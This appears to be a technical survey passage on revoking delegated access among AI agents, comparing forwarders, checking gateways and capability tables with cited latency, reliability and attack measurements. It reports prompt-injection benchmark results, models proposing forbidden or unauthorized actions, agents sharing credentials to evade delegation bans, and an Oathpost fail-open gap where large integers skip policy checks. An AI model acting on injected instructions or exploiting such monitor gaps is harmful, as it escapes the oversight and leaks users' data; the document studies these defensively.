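Some systems keep a graph of delegations and calculate the effect of each revocation. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result as the agents that could trace their permission back to a source before the revocation and no longer can. For a graph *G* and a revoked delegation *e*, the set of agents that lose access is

reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*})

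where reach means everyone connected to a source of permission by a path of delegations, and ∖ means "minus". In the example, the agents with access before Alice cuts off A are {A, B, S, D}. Without the arrow from Alice to A, only {B, S} remain. The difference is

{A, B, S, D} ∖ {B, S} = {A, D}

These are the same agents that lose all their access when Alice uses her forwarder. The one difference is that S loses `viaA` under the forwarders, so it can't continue A's work if it keeps its references separate. VERA calculates only whether S still has permission, and S does.

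Liu and colleagues compare their rule with two simpler ones. A *tree cascade* revokes the access of A and everything below it, so S would lose its access even though B still needs it. The other rule also works downwards but stops at the boundary of one organization, so if another company ran D, D could keep access it should lose. Zhu and Wang add that a tree cascade can still miss work that an agent has handed to something outside the tree, such as a message in a queue.

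Whether a cascade cuts off too much depends on what the tree contains. *DelegateGuard* (2026) keeps a central table of capabilities, each listed with its holder and the capability it came from. Revoking a capability also revokes all its descendants. S would have two entries in this table, one descended from A's capability and one from B's, and revoking A's would disable only the first. The problem Liu and colleagues describe arises when the system treats S as a single item with a single parent.

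Calculating each revocation separately can also give the wrong result. Suppose A and B both withdraw their delegations to S. Removing either one alone leaves S with access through the other, so a program that calculated the two results separately and then combined them would not revoke S's access. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the groups of revocations. VERA avoids the error by removing all the revoked delegations before it recalculates. With forwarders, A and B each turn off a forwarder, and both of S's references stop working.

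The main test used LangGraph. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and recorded who delegated to whom. They then calculated the effect of withdrawing 1,960 delegations. In 320 cases, an agent had another source of permission:

| Rule | Shared agents that kept access | Exactly the right result |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 320 of 320 | 100% |
| Tree cascade | 0 of 320 | 35.7% |

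The rule that stopped at organizational boundaries gave the right result in 49 percent of withdrawals. It missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct set extended into another organization.

VERA's perfect score is expected because its own formula defines the right answer. How often the simpler rules disagree with VERA is more useful to know, although that depends on the workflows Liu and colleagues chose. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by other people, and 31 of the graphs had at least one step that could be reached from several others. This suggests that shared workers are common, although a workflow graph isn't a record of permissions.

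VERA is designed for companies that don't share a central server. The company that runs the delegating agent signs each delegation, and the company that runs the receiving agent signs a list of all the delegations that agent has accepted. Somebody checking a revocation can then tell if a delegation is missing from the evidence. The result is exact only for the revocations the checker has seen, and Liu and colleagues leave it to other systems to deliver the revocations. With a forwarder, Alice can cut off A without notifying the folder, but every request has to pass through the forwarder.

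VERA also assumes that one surviving source of permission is enough. Sometimes Alice may want S to work only while both A and B agree. Forwarders can express this if she puts two in a row:

```
inner, revokerForA = makeCaretaker(folder)
outer, revokerForB = makeCaretaker(inner)
```

She gives `outer` to S and one revoker to each of the other agents. Either of those agents can now cut S off without needing access to the folder.

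### The history a system has to keep

Suppose a system records only that A, B, S and D currently have access. If Alice then cuts off A, the list doesn't show whether S should lose access too. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies how much more a system needs to record.

In their basic example, Agent 2 has scheduled a data export. In one version, an organization delegates to Agent 1, which delegates to Agent 2. In the other, the organization has also delegated to Agent 2 directly. Both agents have access in both versions, and the same parties can reach one another through delegations. If the organization cuts off Agent 1, the system should stop Agent 2's export in the first version and allow it in the second.

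The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Choi and colleagues start with a chain in which the owner delegates to the first agent, the first to the second, and so on. Adding a shortcut from an earlier party to a later agent doesn't change who can reach whom. With *N* agents there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and each may or may not exist, so there are

2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

possible histories that look the same now. For ten agents, there are 45 possible shortcuts. Any of them could matter later, because somebody might revoke all the other delegations to the agent at its end. The system therefore needs at least 45 yes-or-no facts to handle every future revocation correctly.

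If nobody could ever revoke access, the system would need to record only whether each agent has it. Limiting each agent to one source of access at a time also reduces what the system must record, but then S couldn't keep working for B after losing its access through A.

Forwarders meet this requirement by keeping the information in the references themselves. S's possession of `viaB` is the record that B delegated to S, so the system doesn't need a separate copy of the graph to decide whether a request can go through.

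Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. Each test used a pair of histories with the same current permissions. Both were followed by the same revocation and the same question, but the correct answers were opposite. A model succeeded only if it got both right. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history, and on none when it had a short summary instead. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so no model could have told them apart, however well it reasoned.

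In a different test, two models kept their own notes as events arrived. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its notes, compared with 94 from an exact record. Gemma answered 61 correctly from its notes and 88 from the exact record. The exact record would have fitted in the space allowed for notes, so lack of room doesn't explain the difference. In some cases the notes passed Choi and colleagues' checks, but the model still answered incorrectly.

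In further runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions when nothing enforced the rules, and all eight took effect. When a separate program checked each action against a trusted record, Qwen again attempted eight, and the program blocked them all. These were artificial tests with a handful of models, but they support keeping the record of delegations outside the model and enforcing it there.

### Forbidding agents to delegate

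Alice might try to avoid chains by forbidding A to pass on its access. Many systems have a setting that forbids delegation or limits the number of hops. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues that such settings usually make a system less secure.

In Karp's example, a user can query and update a database but isn't allowed to delegate. They want to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. It would be safe to give the program only query permission, but the system forbids that, so they might give it their own credential, which also lets it make updates. The owner can then no longer tell the program from the user or revoke the program's access separately.

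A limit on the number of hops causes a different problem, because Alice would have to know how other people's systems work internally to choose the right number. If she allows three hops, a supplier's system may stop working when the supplier adds a security check that takes a fourth.

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) describes a debate among the designers of an earlier certificate system. Some wanted no restriction on delegation, because a person who couldn't delegate a permission could still lend out their secret key or sign requests for somebody else. The group rejected a numerical limit on chain length because nobody could predict how many hops people would need, and because such a limit doesn't prevent someone from delegating to a thousand people directly.

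Even so, the group included a flag to forbid delegation. They assumed that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. A person could still sign requests for others, but a poor network connection might make this impractical. The flag also had a legitimate use, since a government department might want a direct legal agreement with every manufacturer it authorized, and so forbid manufacturers to authorize one another.

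Forwarders make the case against banning delegation clearer. When A wraps `folderForA` for S, A's forwarder only relays S's requests. Alice's forwarder receives the same messages whether they began with A or S, so it can't enforce a ban without also blocking A's own work. If the ban leads A to share its credential with S instead, A can no longer cut off S separately. Only Alice can revoke access, and doing so cuts off both A and S.

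A ban is more practical if Alice controls everything A can reach. She could keep the credential outside A's environment, as in the proxies described earlier, and block A from communicating with S. Bucci and colleagues accept that the most restrictive environments can prevent both sharing and relaying. Confining an AI agent this way is easier than confining an employee, but A then couldn't get help from S.

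Karp would replace a ban on delegation with a request, such as "Please do not delegate", and have the system record any exceptions and the reasons for them. This relies on most people wanting to follow the rules unless the rules stop them from doing their jobs. But Bucci and colleagues expect agents to ignore restrictions on delegation and to share credentials more readily than people, because the threat of punishment is unlikely to deter agents.

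Karp's argument rests on years of consulting experience, and neither Karp nor Bucci and colleagues measure how often people or agents get around a ban. But how they could do so is clear enough, and agents' indifference to rules is as much a problem for a polite request not to delegate as for a flag forbidding it. If A is going to involve S anyway, Alice is better off if A can do so through its own forwarder. A limit on hops may still be useful for stopping a faulty agent from creating helpers that create more helpers without end. *DelegateGuard* stores the remaining number of hops with each capability, which would be enough to stop such a chain, but not to stop an agent from creating a thousand helpers directly.

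## What a forwarder at every hop costs

If each agent wraps its access in a forwarder before passing it on, every agent in the chain can cut off the agents below it. But requests take longer, more things can break, and somebody has to keep track of all the switches that revoke access. Redell had similar doubts about his own chains of links and hoped that fast hardware would hide the delay. For AI agents, the delay depends mostly on how many times a request crosses a network.

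### Delay

Suppose a request passes through *n* forwarders, and each adds a time *c* to the call, counting both the request and the answer. An agent that makes *k* calls one after another waits an extra

*k* · *n* · *c*

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, and each call passes through five forwarders. If the forwarders are on different machines and each adds 20 milliseconds (ms) per call, the agent waits an extra 100 seconds in total. If they run in the same process and each adds 100 nanoseconds, the extra wait is half a millisecond.

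Twenty milliseconds is a reasonable guess for a network round trip. Lumenize's *capn web comparison performance* timed round trips with Cap'n Web, Cloudflare's library for calling objects on other machines. A round trip between two programs on one computer took 0.156 ms, while one from the eastern United States to Cloudflare's network rarely takes less than about 20 ms.

The formula applies when the agent waits for each answer before making its next call. If ten agents split the work and run in parallel, making 100 calls each, the extra wait falls from 100 seconds to 10.

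A program can also save time by sending several dependent requests together. In an example from Cap'n Proto's *RPC Protocol*, a program opens a directory over a satellite link, opens a file in it, asks for the file's size and reads the contents. This would normally take four round trips, because each step needs the answer to an earlier one. With *promise pipelining*, the program addresses later requests to the objects that earlier requests will return, so all four together take one round trip. Spritely, a project for building social networks without central servers, uses the same technique.

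A forwarder preserves the benefit of pipelining only if it relays later requests without waiting for the first answer. Pipelining is less useful to a language model, which usually has to read one answer before deciding what to do next. It would help more in a script the model had written.

### Measured delays

*MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) timed messages between programs on the same machine at 0.01 ms through standard input and output and 0.39 ms over HTTP. Its figures for remote servers are estimates based on typical network delays.

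*Cartograph* (2026) compared calls to a small test tool with and without a gateway. The gateway added about 5 ms, or 0.8 percent. The percentage is low partly because every call also started a new Python program and set up an MCP connection, which together took about 650 ms. If the connection had stayed open, 5 ms would have been a larger share of a much shorter call.

*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that had been in use at Alibaba Cloud for eight months. The gateway handled a request in 2.8 ms on average without session records and 4.6 ms with them. The average rose to 16.3 ms when four copies of the gateway shared sessions, because a request often reached a copy that had to look up the session in a shared store. Gateway copies that shared a revocation switch would face a similar choice between slow lookups and local records that might be out of date.

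Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, measured much longer delays in Oathpost, a system that checks each tool call with two policy engines and writes an audit record before it answers. On one laptop, the median delay was 39.5 ms when the check began in the agent's own process, 54.7 ms through a web proxy and 91.8 ms through an MCP gateway. Even the first arrangement was slow because the agent had to wait for a separate decision service and its database. A forwarder that checks and logs every request in this way adds far more delay than one that only checks a switch. Shaw considers the ranking more informative than the exact times, since the test setup probably inflated some of them.

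Other gateway features can take longer still. In *GatewayBench* (2026), tool calls through gateways that only forwarded them took about 0.6 seconds, including the tool's running time. Calls through a more elaborate gateway took between 2.6 and 5.4 seconds, because it returned long lists of servers and tools whenever an agent ran a search.

Most of these delays are small compared with the time a language model takes. In the Alibaba tests, an agent took an average of 6.2 seconds to get a list of 15 recommended tools, choose one and send the call. At that rate, 1,000 calls would take about 6,200 seconds, or an hour and three quarters, even if the tools answered instantly. The table uses this figure to estimate the effect of five forwarders. It combines separate measurements, so the results are only illustrations.

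| Delay at each forwarder | Added to 1,000 calls | Share of 6,200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 ms (HTTP on one machine) | 2 seconds | 0.03% |
| 2.8 ms (Alibaba's gateway without sessions) | 14 seconds | 0.2% |
| 20 ms (a network trip) | 100 seconds | 1.6% |
| 91.8 ms (Shaw's MCP gateway) | 459 seconds | 7.4% |

The share would be smaller for agents with slow tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured ten agent applications, with runs lasting from seconds to several hours, and found that most of the time went on work outside the language model. Generating text also takes a while. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) describes agents that write 100 to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) in each of tens of rounds.

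The share would be much larger for a script that makes many requests without consulting a model. If an agent's script reads 100,000 records one at a time through five forwarders that each add 20 ms, it waits almost three extra hours.

### When a forwarder is down

A request fails if any forwarder on its path is down, even if the target is working. If each forwarder is up for a proportion *p* of the time, and they fail independently, a chain of *n* forwarders is up for

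*p*^*n*

of the time. For example, if each is up 99.9 percent of the time, five in a row are up about 99.5 percent of the time. That is roughly 44 hours of downtime a year instead of nine. Five forwarders in the same process would usually fail together, so the chain would be about as reliable as one of them.

A single gateway also avoids multiplying the failures, but every agent then depends on it and on whatever it needs to make a decision. The Alibaba gateway, for example, came to depend on its shared session store. In the worst case, three requests from an agent led to six interactions with the store and its messaging system.

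A crashed caretaker forwards nothing, so Bob can't use it to get around a revocation. A gateway may instead *fail open*, letting calls through when it can't get a decision. Oathpost does this by default and raises an alert. If Alice revoked an agent's access and the decision service then crashed, the agent's next call could still go through.

An agent might be able to cause such a failure. Shaw found that Oathpost's connection to coding agents couldn't process whole numbers of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it never queried the decision service about calls that contained one. If set to fail closed, it refused these calls. If set to fail open, it gave no verdict and only added one to a counter of missing records. Shaw didn't test this with a real coding agent, which might have had its own checks, but recommends failing closed wherever an organization relies on the policy.

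*Bounded Agents* describes a stricter design that refuses any call it can't record, so a fault in the record-keeping stops all the agents' work.

### How many forwarders there are

If every agent delegates to *b* others, down to depth *d*, and each delegation has its own forwarder, the total is

*b* + *b*² + ... + *b*^*d*

With *b* = 3 and *d* = 4, this comes to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. If each agent has ten tools, with a separate forwarder for each tool, there are 1,200 forwarders. These numbers are illustrations too, since real agents don't delegate so evenly.

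No request in this example passes through more than four forwarders, but 81 of the 120 agents are at the bottom, so if every agent makes the same number of calls, the average request passes through about three and a half.

Forwarders use little memory if they are small objects. At 200 bytes each, 1,200 of them take up 240 kilobytes. As separate processes of 20 megabytes each, they would need 24 gigabytes. A forwarder stays in memory as long as someone holds a reference to it, so agents that create helpers freely need a limit, much like the one Redell proposed for his central table.

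### The detour through Alice's machine

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are on three different machines, and Alice sends Bob a direct reference to Carol. In a simple system, Alice's machine keeps relaying Bob's requests to Carol. More advanced systems use a *three-party handoff*, after which Bob's machine connects directly to Carol's. Cap'n Proto includes this handoff in the higher levels of its protocol.

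Webber (2020), in *3-vat/machine handoffs, certificates only, no handoff tables required*, planned a version that uses certificates and allows for Bob's and Carol's machines never having communicated before. Spritely Institute's *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network* says that handoffs of this kind let programmers share references without thinking about the network. They are hard to finish, though. Cap'n Proto's developer wanted to complete them before version 1.0 of its main implementation, but released that version without them, ten years after the first release (Cap'n Proto, 2023).

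If Alice gives Bob a caretaker for Carol that runs on Alice's machine, a handoff can't shorten the path from Bob to Carol. Bob's reference is to the caretaker, and his machine is already connected to Alice's. Connecting him directly to Carol would bypass Alice's revocation switch.

The detour can be long. Suppose Bob and Carol are in the same data center, and a round trip from either of them to Alice takes 40 ms. Bob could call Carol directly in 1 ms, but a call through Alice's caretaker takes 80 ms. If Bob then gives Ted access through a caretaker on Bob's machine, Ted's requests go to Bob, then to Alice, then to Carol.

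### Putting the forwarder beside the target

Alice can avoid the detour by creating the caretaker on Carol's machine. Suppose that machine has a caretaker maker that she can use remotely:

```
carolForBob, bobRevoker = makerOnCarolsMachine.makeCaretaker(carol)
bob.foo(carolForBob)
```

Bob now has a reference to an object on Carol's machine, so a handoff can connect him to it directly. His requests still go through the caretaker, but it forwards them within that machine. Bob can create Ted's caretaker there too. A request through a chain of five caretakers then takes one network trip and five short local steps.

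This arrangement also keeps Bob's access working when Alice's computer is off. However, Alice's revoke message has to cross the network, as it would with any switch beside the target, so an expiry time is a useful backup.

Alice also has to trust Carol's machine to run the caretaker properly. This usually adds little risk, because whoever controls that machine could let Bob use Carol anyway. But many outside services, such as email providers, won't let Alice install a caretaker on their machines, so she has to run a proxy elsewhere. Placing the proxy close to the service or the agent would at least shorten the detour.

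A direct connection can expose more than the caretaker. In *Bootstrap interface availability after third party introduction*, Popham (2015) asked whether Cap'n Proto would give introduced machines access to each other's *bootstrap interface*, the object that a machine provides to anyone who connects. Kenton Varda, who created Cap'n Proto, replied that the interface would be available on all connections in the same network. If Carol's machine provides something sensitive through its bootstrap interface, Bob's machine can request it. Relaying Bob's requests through Alice could have avoided a direct connection between the two machines.

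### A gateway that checks the whole chain

An alternative to nested forwarders is to send each request to one gateway, which checks every delegation that led to it. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built such a system for agents that use MCP tools. A call goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call and states its purpose.
2. A policy engine checks the agent, the purpose, the arguments, and what else the agent has permission to do in the same session.
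3. If everything is in order, the engine issues a signed token for one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls.
4. The gateway checks the token and forwards the call.

In the banking example, a token to send money is valid for 30 seconds and one payment. The agent must already have a token for checking the balance. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions, so an attacker can't redirect the payment just by putting another name in a document.

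An agent can delegate by signing a child token for another agent in the same session. The child token must be for the same action and resource. If *b* is the number of calls allowed, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed, with a prime (′) marking the child's values, then

*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

When an agent uses a child token, the gateway follows the chain back to the original token. At each hop it checks the signature, the limits, and whether the delegation has been revoked. Revoking one token therefore disables every token below it without the system having to find them. The gateway repeats these checks on each call instead of storing the result, so it avoids the cached answers that Redell's system had to discard.

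Suresh and Gao measured these checks over 10,000 repetitions. The median was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token, 79.9 to verify one, and 151.4 for a three-level chain. If each further level adds a similar amount, a ten-level chain would take less than half a millisecond. A request to a gateway on another machine would take much longer.

They also ran two standard sets of attacks in which hidden instructions try to make an agent misuse its tools:

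| Attacks | Model | Success without AGENTCAP | Success with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (949) | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo (949) | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent (1,054) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent (1,054) | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

The protection lowered completion rates on AgentDojo tasks without an attack, by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Most users would notice seven more failures per hundred tasks long before they noticed an extra fifth of a millisecond per call. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

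These attacks mainly tested the policy's restrictions on individual calls. In separate delegation tests, AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated access or use it in an unrelated session. A further 593 software tests covered revocation and other functions. Suresh and Gao do not report how long a revocation takes.

AGENTCAP can also revoke access automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused call or other anomaly reduces the score by 30 percent:

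0.8 → 0.56 → 0.392 → 0.274

With the default settings, an agent loses write access after the second anomaly and all access after the third. This works without anyone watching, but an attacker who tricks an agent into proposing three forbidden calls can also stop the agent's legitimate work.

### A table that marks every descendant

A system can also do more of the work during revocation, as *DelegateGuard* does by marking every descendant in its central table. In the example with 120 agents, revoking one of the three top agents means marking it and the 39 agents below it, or 400 entries if each agent has ten tools.

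After that, the monitor could refuse a call by checking only the caller's own entry. DelegateGuard also checks the ancestors on every call, so it would still refuse a capability that the marking had missed. This is useful because a worker may take a job from a queue after the user has canceled the task.

Besides the holder and the parent capability, each entry lists the purpose of the work, the kinds of data it may move, what it may do with them, and where it may send them. A child's entry can't include anything missing from its parent's. Checking a call took one to two microseconds in a test with 20,000 repetitions. AGENTCAP's checks took longer, probably because they have to verify digital signatures, but the two systems weren't tested on the same machine.

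DelegateGuard's developers tested revocation on five office jobs, including sorting email and summarizing a contract. In each one, the user canceled the task, and a worker then tried to send data it had been allowed to send before the cancellation. DelegateGuard refused all five attempts, while a fixed list of permitted tools allowed them all. The test confirms that revocation reaches the workers, but it is too small to show how the system would perform with thousands of entries, and it didn't time the marking.

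In another test, two small language models read malicious instructions in 45 situations. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the forbidden action in 42 of them and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked the action every time. Stronger models might have resisted more often, but the monitor's decision doesn't depend on the model.

In longer conversations, DelegateGuard reduced data leaks from 38 of 45 jobs to 9. All nine were code reviews. The worker was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read, and it put the secret in that comment. A system that ignores message content cannot prevent this without also blocking legitimate comments.

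### Comparing the three designs

Suppose an agent is *n* hops from Alice and has *m* agents below it.

| | Nested forwarders | Gateway that checks every hop | Table that marks descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each call | *n* forwarding steps, which may be on different machines | One trip to the gateway and *n* checks | One trip to the monitor and one lookup |
| Work to cut the agent off | One switch | One mark | *m* + 1 marks |
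| If a component fails | Requests through that forwarder stop | Every agent's requests stop, or go through unchecked | Every agent's requests stop, or go through unchecked |
| Who has to agree on it | Each grantor and recipient | Everyone in the system | Everyone in the system |

DelegateGuard does more than the last column requires, because it checks the ancestors as well.

Marking descendants in a table takes less work than checking every hop when calls are common and revocations are rare, but the difference would rarely matter unless the table were spread over several machines. If an agent four hops down makes 1,000 calls, a gateway that checks every hop does 4,000 checks. A table needs 1,000 lookups, plus a few hundred marks if somebody revokes access. At 50 microseconds each, the 4,000 checks take 0.2 seconds, while 1,000 network trips of 20 ms take 20 seconds.

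Nested forwarders can be nearly as fast if they all run beside the target, because a request then also makes one network trip. They are slow when each grantor runs a forwarder on a separate machine.

Who will run the system usually matters more. A company that controls all its agents can send their requests through one gateway and keep its records there. Companies that don't share a gateway can still wrap one another's references. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately administered agents to future work.

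### Keeping track of the switches

Twelve hundred revokers are hard for a person to manage, even though a computer can store them easily. A revoker doesn't identify the agent it would cut off, so Alice needs a record of who received each forwarder, from whom, for what job, and when the job should end. If she picks the wrong revoker in an emergency, she stops an innocent agent and leaves the dangerous one running.

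If agent A creates a forwarder for S and then shuts down, A's revoker may be lost, and then nobody can cut off S alone. The program that starts the agents could prevent this by keeping all their revokers.

Having all of an agent's tools share one switch would also cut the 1,200 switches to 120. A further switch for the whole job would let Alice stop everything at once. If access ended automatically, as in PORTICO, she would have fewer live switches to think about. AGENTCAP's tokens can be so short-lived that refusing to issue new ones achieves much of what revocation would.

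Gateways replace some of this record-keeping with rules that somebody has to write. *Bounded Agents* counts these rules for several kinds of work. An office system with 32 tools needed 15 rules against dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email. A travel system with 28 tools needed seven. The number depends more on what the organization wants to prevent than on how many tools it has.

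Small mistakes in these rules can let many attacks through. When *Bounded Agents* left out one forbidden pair of actions, 39.9 percent of data-stealing attacks in one test succeeded, compared with none under the full set. In DelegateGuard, adding one outside address to the permitted destinations allowed 30 of 45 attacks. DelegateGuard still blocked the 15 that relied on revoked access.

Software can find some of these errors in advance. Suresh and Gao's policy checker detected that no agent could get permission to delete a customer's record, because two of the rules contradicted each other. The number of rules is only a rough measure of the burden on people, because it doesn't show how many hours they spend writing and correcting rules or how often they choose the wrong switch.

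### Forwarders only where trust changes

Alice doesn't need separate switches for two agents if she would always cut them off together. Suppose the three agents at the top of the example belong to different companies, and each company runs all the agents below its own. Alice could put forwarders only between herself and the companies. She would need three forwarders instead of 120, or 30 with a separate one for each tool, and each request would pass through one forwarder instead of up to four. A company that wanted finer control could add its own forwarders.

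This fits Redell's examples of businesses that rent software to one another, but with AI agents trust can also change inside a company. Two copies of the same model may be equally reliable until one of them opens a malicious web page. In DelegateGuard's main example, a worker whose only job is to format a contract reads a clause with instructions to send the contents to an outside address. Alice couldn't tell from an organization chart that this worker needed its own switch, but she has to put the switch in place beforehand.

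Agents also pass text to one another, so it is hard to predict which of them will never see anything malicious. That is a reason to put forwarders within companies as well as at the boundaries between them. A forwarder that can run beside its target adds very little delay, so delay is a poor reason to leave it out. The extra switches are a better reason, but grouping them by agent and by job makes them easier to manage.

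A forwarder that filters requests also has to be placed where it can read the information it needs. In Shaw's system, a web proxy can read a request's destination address but not the tool's definition. An MCP gateway can read the tool's name and arguments, but not necessarily where the tool will send the data. The proxy couldn't handle 367 of the 1,540 test cases and the gateway couldn't handle 1,195, although most of the gateway's gaps came from how Shaw set up the tests. A caretaker that only turns access on or off doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to inspect the requests.

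Giving an agent its own revocable forwarder makes sense if the agent reads outside material, works for another company, or might keep its access after the job ends. A short-lived helper can often do without one if it runs in the same process as its parent, sees the same text, and stops when the parent stops. Cutting off the helper alone would achieve little, because the parent would still have the same access and might be following the same malicious instructions.
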